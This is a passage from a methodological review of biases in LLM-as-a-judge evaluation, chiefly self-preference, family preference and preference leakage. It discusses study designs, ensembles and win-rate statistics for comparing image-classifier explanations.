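Many developers train new models on text that an existing model wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, asked whether a judge then favours its "students". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. Two students then competed, with each of their teachers as judge. For each student, the measure is

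excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

and the *preference leakage score* is the average excess of the two students. In an invented example, each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, so the score is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the actual score was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then made the judge a more distant relative of the model that wrote the training data:

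| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same series (for example, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same maker, different series (for example, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |

The second row gives two figures, one from reusing the original prompts and one from using new ones. So a judge's preferences can persist almost unchanged through two rounds of training, and having the same developer makes little difference. Leakage also increased with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and there was no safe threshold.

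This bias did not appear everywhere. Between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. The score measures how far two judges differ, so a preference that both teachers share would cancel out.

Recognition can't easily explain why the judges favoured their own students' text. When asked to identify that text, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing, or less often. The text did carry marks of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to tell three students' responses apart did so with 82.4% accuracy.

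Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the responses to remove their original style, format or wording, one at a time. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the format reduced it to 9.8%, and removing the wording reduced it to 11.2%. For students of Llama and Gemini, removing either the style or the format reduced leakage from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but removing the wording reduced it only to 18.2%.

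Chen and colleagues found much the same for self-preference itself. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in one "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, the models scored only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The size of this drop is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of starting scores for the two models.

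If shared training data makes a judge and another model write alike, the judge should be less likely to prefer its own answers to the other model's. Its judgements may still be unfair, because both models may gain an advantage over a third that writes differently.

### Judges and writers from one family

Models in the same family share some combination of maker, base model, components and training data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' preference for text from their own family, using text models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge assessed its own text. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared texts from all six pairings of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie.

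| Family of the writer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The Llama difference is 3.4 before rounding. The four differences average 6.7 points, and all are statistically significant. Each row compares judges of the same writer, so answer quality doesn't affect the result. If each row instead compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the difference would be 16.0 points for Qwen, whose answers were the best of the four, and −0.4 for Yi, whose answers were the worst.

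Quality could still explain part of the corrected differences. But adding the human verdict to the statistical model did not reduce the family effect on the 248 comparisons where two people had agreed on a verdict. The ties may make this effect look smaller than it is, because the judges reversed 55.4% of their choices when the order changed. The average difference was 21.1 points on the pairs with consistent choices, though these pairs are a selected group in which some judges count more than others.

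The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, giving its tokens a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They caution that the 61% should not be read as the share of the effect caused by predictability, since a common cause might make text from the same family both easier to predict and better by the judge's standards. They suggest an experiment that changes how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

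The evidence for VLMs comes from the captions Koyama and colleagues used to measure self-preference. Four of their 12 models build on Qwen language models. These four gave one another's captions 12 scores, and nine were above the judges' average. That was the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four.

The LLaVA family shows a one-way preference, with an older model favouring its successors about as strongly as itself. When judging without reference captions, LLaVA-1.5-13B rated its own captions 1.26 standard deviations above the judges' average, and those of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision 1.40 and 1.30 above. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and its connector, the component that passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model.

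Koyama and colleagues presume that these shared parts cause the preference, but they did not vary the connector and the data separately. Models that are not known to be related can also favour each other's text. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different makers, strongly favoured each other's captions, and outsiders can't find out why without access to the training data.

### Predictions for explanations of image models

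None of these experiments used explanations of an image classifier, so what they imply for such explanations is inference.

A free-text reason for "Red-headed Woodpecker" can reveal which model wrote it through how it opens, the order in which it describes the bird and how it hedges. A bare list ("a red head", "a white wing patch") contains few such clues, so recognition should bias a judge more when it compares two VLMs' paragraphs than when it compares two CBMs' lists.

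When a VLM judge compares a paragraph with a list, it may not need to recognise a particular writer's style, because only the paragraph looks like something a VLM would write. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, when shown one summary at a time, tended to label it as their own regardless of who had written it. If a VLM judge does the same with another VLM's paragraph, it could favour that paragraph over the list.

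Familiarity probably also favours the paragraph, since fluent sentences are likely to be easier to predict than a string of separate phrases. In the MM-CBM study, both effects would have worked against the CBM, which won anyway. If so, its win rates would be too low, although other biases, such as a preference for detail, could have raised them. Researchers could easily test the familiarity effect by recording the probability the judge assigns to each explanation.

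Shared belief affects how judges rate lists as much as how they rate paragraphs. A judge that would name the red head first may prefer any explanation that starts with it, so a faithful list that starts with the tree trunk might lose. Removing every trace of style would not prevent this and might give agreement more weight, as happened when Mahbub and Feng's judges paraphrased the other answer.

A concept list can also contain a language model's wording, because language models often write the vocabulary. For example, a GPT judge of the label-free CBM would read phrases that GPT-3 proposed. Any resulting bias is probably small for a bare list. In Li and colleagues' tests, wording mattered less than style and format, and a judge from a different series showed little leakage. The bias could be larger if a language model also turns the concepts into sentences.

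To test whether judges favour their own family's wording, a researcher could have models from two families name the same concepts of one concept bottleneck model and write explanations from them, keeping each concept's contribution the same. Judges from both families would then score both versions. If each judge scored its own family's version higher than the other judge did, the wording would be the likely cause, because the classifier and its reasons would be identical.

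## Designs that keep the judge apart from the explainer

Under *role separation*, no model judges a comparison that includes its own explanation. This prevents self-preference whatever its cause, but it leaves other biases in place, and some ways of applying it cost much more than others. For example, suppose that a CBM and two VLMs each explain 1,000 bird photographs, and that a judge compares the CBM's explanation with each VLM's in both orders.

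### An outside judge

The simplest design uses a third VLM, which wrote none of the explanations, to judge every pair. This takes 1,000 photographs × 2 rivals × 2 orders, or 4,000 calls. Because the same judge evaluates both rivals, a difference between the two win rates can't come from a change of judge. But any bias in the judge toward features other than quality, such as detail or fluent prose, still affects the result.

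Masala and Leordeanu (2025), in *From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time*, used this design for a different reason. Their method describes a video by first building an explicit graph of its events. They chose not to compare it with commercial VLMs, because the makers don't disclose their training data, and used several of those VLMs as judges instead. However, a language model polishes the method's final wording, so a judge from that model's family would not be fully independent.

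The choice of outside judge can change the result. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges from three makers 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on, then ranked nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordered only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots differently from the users. Two others differed from the users on 6 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna differed on 15.

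More verdicts would probably not have helped Luna. In 23 pairs of chatbots, one was clearly ahead in the users' votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the users' favourite in 22 of these pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Luna did not reliably pick it in 16 of them at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

Without human votes, a researcher might check one judge against another from a different maker. Haiku and Flash-Lite each misjudged only one of the 23 pairs, and it was the same pair, so checking one against the other changed nothing. Each agreed with Luna on only 8 pairs, and 7 of those shared conclusions were right. Checking against Luna therefore removed Luna's other mistakes, but also most of the other judge's correct conclusions. Han and Kim point out that a researcher can't tell which of these situations applies from the agreement between two judges.

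A second judge is still an easy way to check for self-preference after the fact. In *User as Code* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI assistants, Gemini 3 Flash was the main judge and had also generated the answers for all seven systems. Claude Opus 4.7 then rejudged every answer, and the rankings were identical. This was a weak test, because a preference for Gemini's writing would have helped all seven systems about equally.

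### Two models that take turns

*Role alternation* needs no third model. One VLM judges the CBM against the other VLM, and then they swap roles. In the bird example, this also takes 4,000 calls. Shi and colleagues used it for MM-CBM. In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to four VLMs that answered questions about engineering diagrams, so no model scored its own answers. The drawback is that no single judge scores every model, so two results may differ because different judges produced them.

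A small model shows what alternation can and can't separate. The *log-odds* of a win rate *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for an even contest, 0.66 for a win rate of 66% and about 2.1 for 89%. In a Bradley–Terry model, each contestant has a quality score *Q*, and the log-odds that one beats another are the difference between their scores. With two more terms for the judge, the log-odds that judge *j* prefers method A to explainer *e* are

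log-odds = *Q*(A) − *Q*(*e*) + *t*(*j*) − *s*(*j*)

Here *t*(*j*) is the judge's preference for A's format, for example a list of concepts rather than a paragraph. The last term, *s*(*j*), is the judge's self-preference, which applies only when *j* and *e* are the same model.

In the MM-CBM study, Llama judged MM-CBM against LLaVA and chose MM-CBM in 88.7% of pairs, which is a log-odds of 2.06. LLaVA judged MM-CBM against Llama and chose MM-CBM in 65.8%, a log-odds of 0.66. No model judged its own text, so *s* drops out:

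2.06 = *Q*(MM-CBM) − *Q*(LLaVA) + *t*(Llama)

0.66 = *Q*(MM-CBM) − *Q*(Llama) + *t*(LLaVA)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

1.40 = [*Q*(Llama) − *Q*(LLaVA)] + [*t*(Llama) − *t*(LLaVA)]

It is tempting to conclude that Llama is the stronger rival because MM-CBM beat it less often. But the two results have different judges as well as different rivals, and any split of the 1.40 between quality and taste fits them equally well:

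| Quality of Llama's explanations minus LLaVA's | Llama's taste for MM-CBM's format minus LLaVA's | How often Llama's explanations would beat LLaVA's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 0 | 1.40 | 50% |
| −0.50 | 1.90 | 38% |

The first row applies if the results can be taken at face value and both judges like MM-CBM's format equally. In that case, Llama's explanations would beat LLaVA's about 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues don't report that comparison, so nobody can check the prediction against their data. Judging more photographs in the same two cells would make the 1.40 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it.

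A difference in skill between the judges could have the same effect, though the model doesn't include it. If a judge often guesses, every win rate moves towards 50%. If LLaVA had decided 59% of its pairs at random and judged the rest as Llama did, two equally good rivals would have produced the published figures. This is plausible, since even the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B performed close to chance in Zou and colleagues' tests.

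### Which side alternation helps

If LLaVA had judged MM-CBM's explanations against its own, any self-preference would have biased the result against MM-CBM, the method that Shi and colleagues were proposing. Alternation removes that bias and makes the comparison fairer, but it does not protect against biases in MM-CBM's favour, which are the ones a sceptical reader would worry about.

The two self-judged comparisons would therefore have been a useful extra test. Suppose both judges favor MM-CBM's format equally. With Llama judging its own explanations, MM-CBM's log-odds of winning would be 0.66 − *s*(Llama), where *s*(Llama) is Llama's self-preference. MM-CBM would still win most pairs unless that self-preference exceeded 0.66, which is enough to give Llama's text a 66% win rate in an otherwise even contest. If MM-CBM had won even with its rival as judge, readers could be confident that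 separating the judge from the explainer had not created its lead.

The same two comparisons would also measure self-preference. When all four log-odds are available, every quality and taste term appears once in the alternating pair and once in the self-judged pair, so subtracting one total from the other leaves

*s*(LLaVA) + *s*(Llama) = (2.06 + 0.66) − (sum of the two self-judged log-odds)

For example, if MM-CBM had won 80% of the pairs when LLaVA judged itself and 55% when Llama judged itself, the self-judged log-odds would be 1.39 and 0.20. The two self-preferences would add up to 1.13, or 0.56 on average, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 64%. The four comparisons can't show how much of the total comes from each judge. They would have required 10,000 more verdicts on explanations the researchers had already collected.

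LLaVA and Llama may not be fully separate either. LLaVA-v1.5-7B builds on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision is a later Meta model. Any family preference between them would again favour the VLMs' text over MM-CBM's, but the effect is probably small, since Li and colleagues found little leakage between different model series from the same developer.

A bias that both judges share is harder to deal with. If LLaVA and Llama both add 0.66 to the log-odds because MM-CBM's explanations name more things, the statistical model can't separate that bias from higher quality. The published results would then mean that MM-CBM's explanations were no better than Llama's. Two VLMs may well share a bias toward detail, because every judge that Zou and colleagues tested had one.

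### Crossing every judge with every explainer

In a crossed design, every judge assesses every explainer's output, including any of its own. Several studies that measured self-preference used this design. Researchers leave models' judgments of their own explanations out of the main result and use them only to measure bias. If an outside judge joins the two VLMs in the bird example, the design has three judges and two explainers and takes 12,000 calls.

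Researchers can use the self-judged cells to answer questions that separating the roles only avoids. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, even the judges whose medical answers ranked among the weakest favoured their own. Answer quality, position in the prompt, medical specialty and knowing which model had written an answer did not account for the bias, so hiding the names would not have been enough to remove it.

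It matters which scores the researcher compares. In the balanced design that Awuni and colleagues used, a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three is

4/3 × (the family's overall strength + the judge's extra support for it)

which is why Qwen's judge looked so much more biased than Yi's by this measure. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with how good the answers were. Comparing judges of the same writer cancels the strength term and leaves only 4/3 of the extra support.

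*K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests from scientists, applies the same principle to self-judged scores. It takes the gap between the score a judge gives itself and the scores it gives other models, then subtracts the same gap calculated from the other judges' scores. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's text than human labelers do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. If all the judges rate the same comparisons, the human figure cancels out. The human labels then don't correct for a bias that all the judges share, so the result depends on whether the control judges are unbiased.

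This weakness applies to crossed designs in general. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge it for their three translation judges. A bias shared by all three, such as one toward phrases typical of language models, would not show up in the differences.

A crossed design may also reveal suspicious results that it can't explain. Two of the three judges in *K-Bench* were also contestants. One of these, gpt-5.6-sol, ranked its sibling gpt-5.6-luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. The researchers could not tell whether gpt-5.6-sol recognised a related model or disagreed about quality. They called gpt-5.6-luna's pooled ranking the least trustworthy number in the study and recommended either excluding contestants from future panels or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

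### Leaving out the explainer's family

A stricter panel excludes every judge from the same model family as any explainer in the comparison. With three outside judges, the bird example again takes 12,000 calls. This panel removes self-preference and most of the family preference that a single outside judge could reintroduce if it shared a family with one of the explainers.

Awuni and colleagues tested how much one related judge can affect a panel's verdicts, using a balanced panel of one judge per family as the reference. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from the reference in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. The make-up of a panel therefore affects its verdicts, but these figures don't show that the reference panel was right.

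Excluding judges from a contestant's own model family made almost no difference in *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026). CoEval ranks language models without human labels by having models write test questions, answer them and judge the answers. In some tests, an OpenAI model was both judge and contestant, alongside judges from Anthropic and Google. Dropping each contestant's relatives from its panel changed no rankings and moved no score by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exclusion had little bias to remove because the judges were already close to neutral. The OpenAI judge's measured self-preference was inconsistent, at 0.04 on clinical questions and −0.04 on both legal questions and drug interactions.

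Excluding related judges becomes impractical when contestants come from the same few makers as the judges. Han and Kim calculated that leaving out every comparison that involved a judge's own maker would have removed between 31% and 63% of their sample. And if different judges are excluded for each contestant, one contestant can face a more lenient panel than another. Researchers then have to correct for differences in strictness or use only judges that are unrelated to any contestant.

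A judge can also favour another company's models. In the same data, GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's. All five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the users did. Excluding judges from rating their own maker's models would not have removed either tendency.

### Which judges belong in a panel

An ensemble combines the scores or votes of several judges into one. If five judges each add 5 points to their own text, an equally weighted average gives each explainer only 1 extra point. Opposite biases can cancel out. In one of Apartsin and Aperstein's tests, gpt-3.5-turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), while SmolLM2-1.7B tended to give them higher scores (0.23). For the average of all four judges' scores, the correlation was 0.01.

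VLM judges' shared liking for detail would not cancel in this way. Averaging their scores would give a steadier result with the same bias.

Apartsin and Aperstein's main finding is that a panel's composition matters more than its size. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means the panel's average score reflects only differences between the answers, not disagreement among the judges. The two judges that agreed most had a reliability of 0.70. Adding a third judge lowered it to 0.45, and adding a fourth lowered it to 0.40.

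This follows from the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is the average correlation between pairs of judges, a panel of *k* judges has

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A reliability of 0.70 with two judges means that the correlation between them (*r*) is 0.54. A third judge who agreed with them equally well would have raised the reliability to 0.78. Instead, it dropped to 0.45, which means that the average correlation fell to 0.21. Adding the fourth judge lowered the average correlation to 0.14. Extra judges help only if they agree with the others enough to make up for the noise they add.

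The result is weaker evidence on whether the judges should come from different makers. Two of the four judges were OpenAI models and the other two were much smaller open models, so maker and ability changed together. Apartsin and Aperstein note this problem when they discuss length. A fair test would compare a mixed panel with a single-maker panel of equally capable judges. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two judges with the same bias also agree.

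They also tested a way to find bad judges without human labels, which weights each judge by its agreement with the rest. The plain average of four judges' scores correlated at 0.238 with a reference measure of answer quality. When they added three deliberately broken judges, including one that gave random scores, the plain average's correlation fell to 0.126. The weighted average's correlation stayed at 0.228 because the broken judges received almost no weight. But when five bad judges with the same systematic error were combined with four good ones, the method treated the bad majority as the consensus and reversed the ranking.

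This is the best argument for drawing judges from different families, which are less likely to make the same mistake, but such judges still aren't fully independent. Han and Kim's three low-cost judges each came from a different maker. On pairs where all three picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Users' mistakes probably explain some of this gap, since each pair had a single vote and some voters will have picked the worse answer. A majority vote of all five judges put 4 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in a different order from the users, which was worse than either of the two best judges did alone.

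### Pomms

Koyama and colleagues tested an ensemble on VLMs with Pomms, which combines several judges' scores for a caption. An algorithm picks the judges one at a time, and a simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each from 26,382 captions that people had rated. The version that the researchers chose has five judges. This table compares each judge's score for its own captions with Pomms's score for the same captions, both in standard deviations from the judges' average and without reference captions:

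| Writer of the captions | Scored by itself | Scored by Pomms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

For the seven VLMs outside Pomms, scores fell from between 0.86 and 1.84 to between −0.33 and 0.67. LLaVA-OneVision-7B went from overrated to underrated, even though it was one of the five judges.

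A large part of this improvement comes from how self-preference is measured. It is defined here as deviation from the judges' average, and Pomms is a weighted average of five of those judges, so its self-preference scores should be close to zero. If all the judges overrated a certain kind of caption, both Pomms and the average would overrate it.

Comparing the ensemble's scores with people's ratings is a better test of how well it judges, and the gains on that test are small. On new captions from the collection that supplied the training ratings, Pomms had a rank correlation of 0.564 with people, against 0.561 for GPT-4o alone. On a second collection, it did worse than GPT-4o, at 0.590 against 0.615. A version with only GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B did better than GPT-4o on both collections, at 0.566 and 0.627, but had more self-preference than the five-judge version (0.45 against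 0.15). Koyama and colleagues chose the five-judge version because its self-preference was closest to zero.

Their results also support the point that an ensemble's bias depends on which models it includes. InternVL2.5-8B had the strongest self-preference of the 12 judges, and combining it with GPT-4o gave an ensemble with a self-preference of 1.31, higher than GPT-4o's own 1.08. The ensemble's self-preference fell below GPT-4o's only when it also included Eagle2-9B.

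Pomms would need five calls for each explanation, and there is no collection of human ratings of explanations as large as the one it was trained on. A plain average needs no training, and neither does taking the lowest score. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, takes the lowest of three scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4o gives its own answer a 10 instead of a fair 8, and the others give it a 6 and a 7, the result is still 6. But if GPT-4o's fair score were 5 and self-preference raised it to 7, the result would rise from 5 to 6, given the same scores from the others. Taking the minimum also doesn't correct for a judge that marks its rivals down.

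### The smallest design that separates the terms

For the MM-CBM comparison, three judges are enough to separate quality, taste and self-preference. LLaVA and Llama each judge both rivals, and so does one outside VLM. Shi and colleagues have already filled two of the six cells:

| Judge | MM-CBM against LLaVA | MM-CBM against Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 88.7% | Not run (self-judged) |
| LLaVA | Not run (self-judged) | 65.8% |
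| Outside VLM | Not run | Not run |

If the outside judge's taste is defined as zero, its two cells give MM-CBM's lead in quality over each rival. Comparing the two existing results with the outside judge's results for the same rivals then gives Llama's and LLaVA's tastes. The quality leads and tastes together predict the result each judge would give for its own text without self-preference, and *s* is the amount by which the actual result falls short of that prediction.

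Suppose the outside judge prefers MM-CBM to LLaVA in 83% of pairs and to Llama in 70%, which are log-odds of 1.59 and 0.85. Llama's log-odds of choosing MM-CBM over LLaVA are 2.06, so its bias toward MM-CBM's format is 2.06 − 1.59 = 0.47. LLaVA's log-odds of choosing MM-CBM over Llama are 0.66, so its bias is 0.66 − 0.85 = −0.19. Llama's explanations are better than LLaVA's by 1.59 − 0.85 = 0.74, so they would win about 68% of the time, not 80%. Without self-preference, LLaVA should choose MM-CBM over its own text with log-odds of 1.59 − 0.19 = 1.40, or 80% of the time. If it does so in only 72% of pairs, its self-preference is about 0.45.

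Two judges could not do this because they would give only four independent results for five unknowns. Having each judge also compare LLaVA's explanations directly with Llama's would fill two more cells, but in this model each judge's verdict on that pair follows from its other two verdicts.

The outside judge should be unrelated to both rivals, and preferably not from OpenAI, because Shi and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to generate MM-CBM's concepts. Each photograph takes 12 calls (3 judges × 2 rivals × 2 orders), so a thousand photographs take 12,000, slightly more than the 10,000 verdicts in the original study. If the win rates were similar to the published ones and each photograph counted as one verdict, the margin of error on each judge's self-preference would be about 0.33, enough to detect a bias that raised a 50% win rate to 58%. Using all 5,000 photographs would take 60,000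 calls and reduce the margin to about 0.15.

With six results and six unknowns, no result is left to test whether the model fits. If the outside VLM also writes explanations and all three VLMs judge all three rival explanations, there are nine results for eight unknowns, which leaves one to test the fit. This design requires 18 calls per photograph.

Neither version can detect a taste that all three judges share, because the shared taste counts as part of MM-CBM's quality. People could replace the outside judge to detect such a taste, and the model would then measure both VLMs' tastes relative to those of the human judges. For 1,000 photographs, this would take 8,000 calls to the two VLMs and at least 2,000 human judgments.

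## What a win rate says as a number

MM-CBM won 4,433 of 5,000 comparisons against LLaVA, with Llama as judge, and 3,292 of 5,000 against Llama, with LLaVA as judge. With so many comparisons, luck in the choice of photographs matters little. For a win rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives 0.9 percentage points for the first result and 1.3 for the second. The 95% intervals are 87.8% to 89.5% and 64.5% to 67.2%, both far above 50%.

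The first interval supports only the claim that Llama would choose MM-CBM's explanation over LLaVA's in about 88% or 89% of pairs if it answered the same question about more ImageNet photographs of this kind. The second supports the matching claim about LLaVA's choices between MM-CBM's explanations and Llama's. Neither interval applies to the choices of other judges or of people.

Even the narrow claim assumes that the 5,000 comparisons are independent, which is doubtful. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an even sample would contain five photographs of each. MM-CBM computes half of every contribution from the class name, so its lists for the same class tend to share concepts, and a judge that picks one list will probably pick the others. If verdicts within a class had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the second margin would grow from 1.3 to about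 2 points, which is still small.

### Variation that more photographs can't reduce

The choice of judge, the wording of the question and the way the explanations are presented can all change a win rate. A larger sample does not remove these effects, because it repeats the same choices.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter in a related kind of evaluation. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split a language model's internal activity into features. One language model describes each feature, and another scores how well the description matches the feature's activity. The researchers varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three autoencoder designs. On all four scores they tested, these evaluation choices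 together accounted for more of the variation than the design did. For one score on the smaller of two language models, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%.

Much of that variation affected single features and partly cancelled out in the averages. Across four text collections, the average of one score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while another ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. A win rate is also an average, so these smaller shifts are the better guide to how much it would vary. van der Ben and colleagues used the same scoring model throughout, so their results don't show how much variation the choice of judge adds. It can add a lot, since the judges in Ghiasvand and colleagues' study of photo critiques disagreed widely about the same pairs.

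An invented example shows why more photographs don't help with this. Suppose that win rates from different reasonable judges have a standard deviation of 8 points. For the average verdict of such judges, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(8² ÷ number of judges + sampling variance)

With one judge, the margin of error is 15.7 points whether there are 5,000 photographs or 500,000. Using five judges with 1,000 photographs each lowers it to 7.1 points without requiring more verdicts than the original comparison. The two published win rates can't be used to estimate the actual standard deviation across judges, because they differ in the rival as well as the judge.

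### If one method always comes first

Suppose that a judge picks whichever explanation comes first in a share *s* of the pairs and decides the rest on content. If two methods are equally good and one is always listed first, its win rate will be

0.5 + *s* ÷ 2

An *s* of 0.32 would therefore produce the 65.8% win rate against Llama without any difference in quality. An 88.7% win rate would require an *s* of 0.77, which would mean that the judge ignored the content of most pairs.

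Shi and colleagues don't report which explanation came first or whether they randomised or swapped the order. An *s* of 0.32 is plausible for a small judge. Among the five small VLMs that Karadag and colleagues tested, swapping the order changed between 17.2% and 33.2% of verdicts, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B is older than any of them. But some of those changes came from favouring the second position or from indecision, so the bias towards the first position was probably weaker than these percentages suggest. The order could also have put MM-CBM at a disadvantage. If its explanations always came second and *s* was 0.32, LLaVA preferred them in about 97% of the pairs it decided on content.

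Judging each pair in both orders removes the ambiguity. The win rate when listed first minus the win rate when listed second equals *s*. Dividing the win rate when listed second by 1 − *s* gives the judge's preference on the pairs it decided on content. For example, if 65.8% were the average of 75.8% when listed first and 55.8% when listed second, *s* would be 0.20 and the preference would be 55.8% ÷ 0.80, or about 70%. The average is lower because verdicts based on position pull it towards 50%.

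### If the judge makes mistakes

A win rate is often read as an estimate of what people would prefer. Let *θ* be the share of pairs in which people would prefer MM-CBM. Let *q*₁ be how often the judge picks MM-CBM when people would, and *q*₀ how often it picks the rival when people would. The expected win rate is then

win rate = *q*₁ × *θ* + (1 − *q*₀) × (1 − *θ*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to show that an imperfect judge's raw score is generally wrong, no matter how many items the judge evaluates.

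If the judge errs equally in both directions, *q*₁ and *q*₀ both equal *a*, its rate of agreement with people. The highest possible win rate is then *a*, reached when people always prefer MM-CBM. An 88.7% win rate therefore means that either the judge agrees with people on at least 88.7% of these pairs or its mistakes favour MM-CBM.

The best method in CBX-Bench agreed with people on 70.7% of the pairs in which they had a clear preference. If a judge with that accuracy were equally likely to err in either direction, its win rates could never exceed 70.7%, and it would report about 66% if people preferred MM-CBM in 88% of pairs. These figures are only illustrative, because CBX-Bench combined five other models and compared CBMs with one another. Agreement is also usually higher when one explanation is obviously better, which may have been the case when MM-CBM's explanations were compared with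 LLaVA's.

Mistakes that lean one way can have a much larger effect. The table shows what people's preference would have to be for a judge with the given error rates to report 88.7%:

| Picks MM-CBM when people would (*q*₁) | Picks the rival when people would (*q*₀) | People's preference for MM-CBM (*θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 95% | 50% | 86% |
| 95% | 20% | 58% |
| 95% | 15% | 37% |

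In the last row, people prefer the rival in most pairs, but MM-CBM still wins 88.7% of the judge's verdicts. GPT-4o made similarly lopsided errors in Zou and colleagues' tests. It picked the more informative answer in 85.3% of the pairs where people also picked it, and in 73.7% of the pairs where they didn't. If one method always gave the more informative text, this judge would give it a win rate between 73.7% and 85.3%, regardless of which text people preferred.

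### What the percentage leaves out

A win rate ignores the size of each win, so the method that wins more often can have the lower average score. Suppose a judge scores two methods from 1 to 9. On 66 of 100 photographs, method A gets 7 and method B gets 6. On the other 34, A gets 2 and B gets 9. A wins 66% of the comparisons, but its average score is 5.3 and B's is 7.0. A researcher who wanted an explanation method that rarely fails would choose B.

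A win rate also doesn't show whether the winning explanation was good. The published MM-CBM counts have no category for pairs in which neither description was informative. Karadag and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by publishing a score for each method. They add up the five judges' scores for an explanation, subtract 5 and divide by 40 to get a result from 0 to 1. A pair of explanations with totals of 12 and 10 would score 0.175 and 0.125, and a pair with totals of 42 and 40 would score 0.925 and 0.875. Each pair would count as one win, even though both explanations in the first pair are poor.

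A win rate against one rival may also not hold against another. In a separate study by Shi and colleagues, people compared MM-CBM with SpLiCE, an earlier method that also explains images with weighted concepts. They found the explanations of the MM-CBM trained on ImageNet more informative in 66.57% of cases, and those of a version trained on other images in 56.25%. The first figure is close to the 65.8% against Llama but doesn't confirm it, because the rival was different and the judges were human. It is also less precise, since participants saw 100 images per method, and even 100 independent answers would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

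Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the choice of rival affects chatbot rankings. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of 20 chatbots in every pairing, then ranked all 20 by their win rates against each chatbot in turn. On average, 61% of the chatbots had the same rank in any two rankings, but only 20% had the same rank in all 20. This measure is strict, because when two closely matched neighbours swap places, both count as having moved. Still, results reported against a single rival give, in effect, only one of these rankings.

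### Preferences that run in a circle

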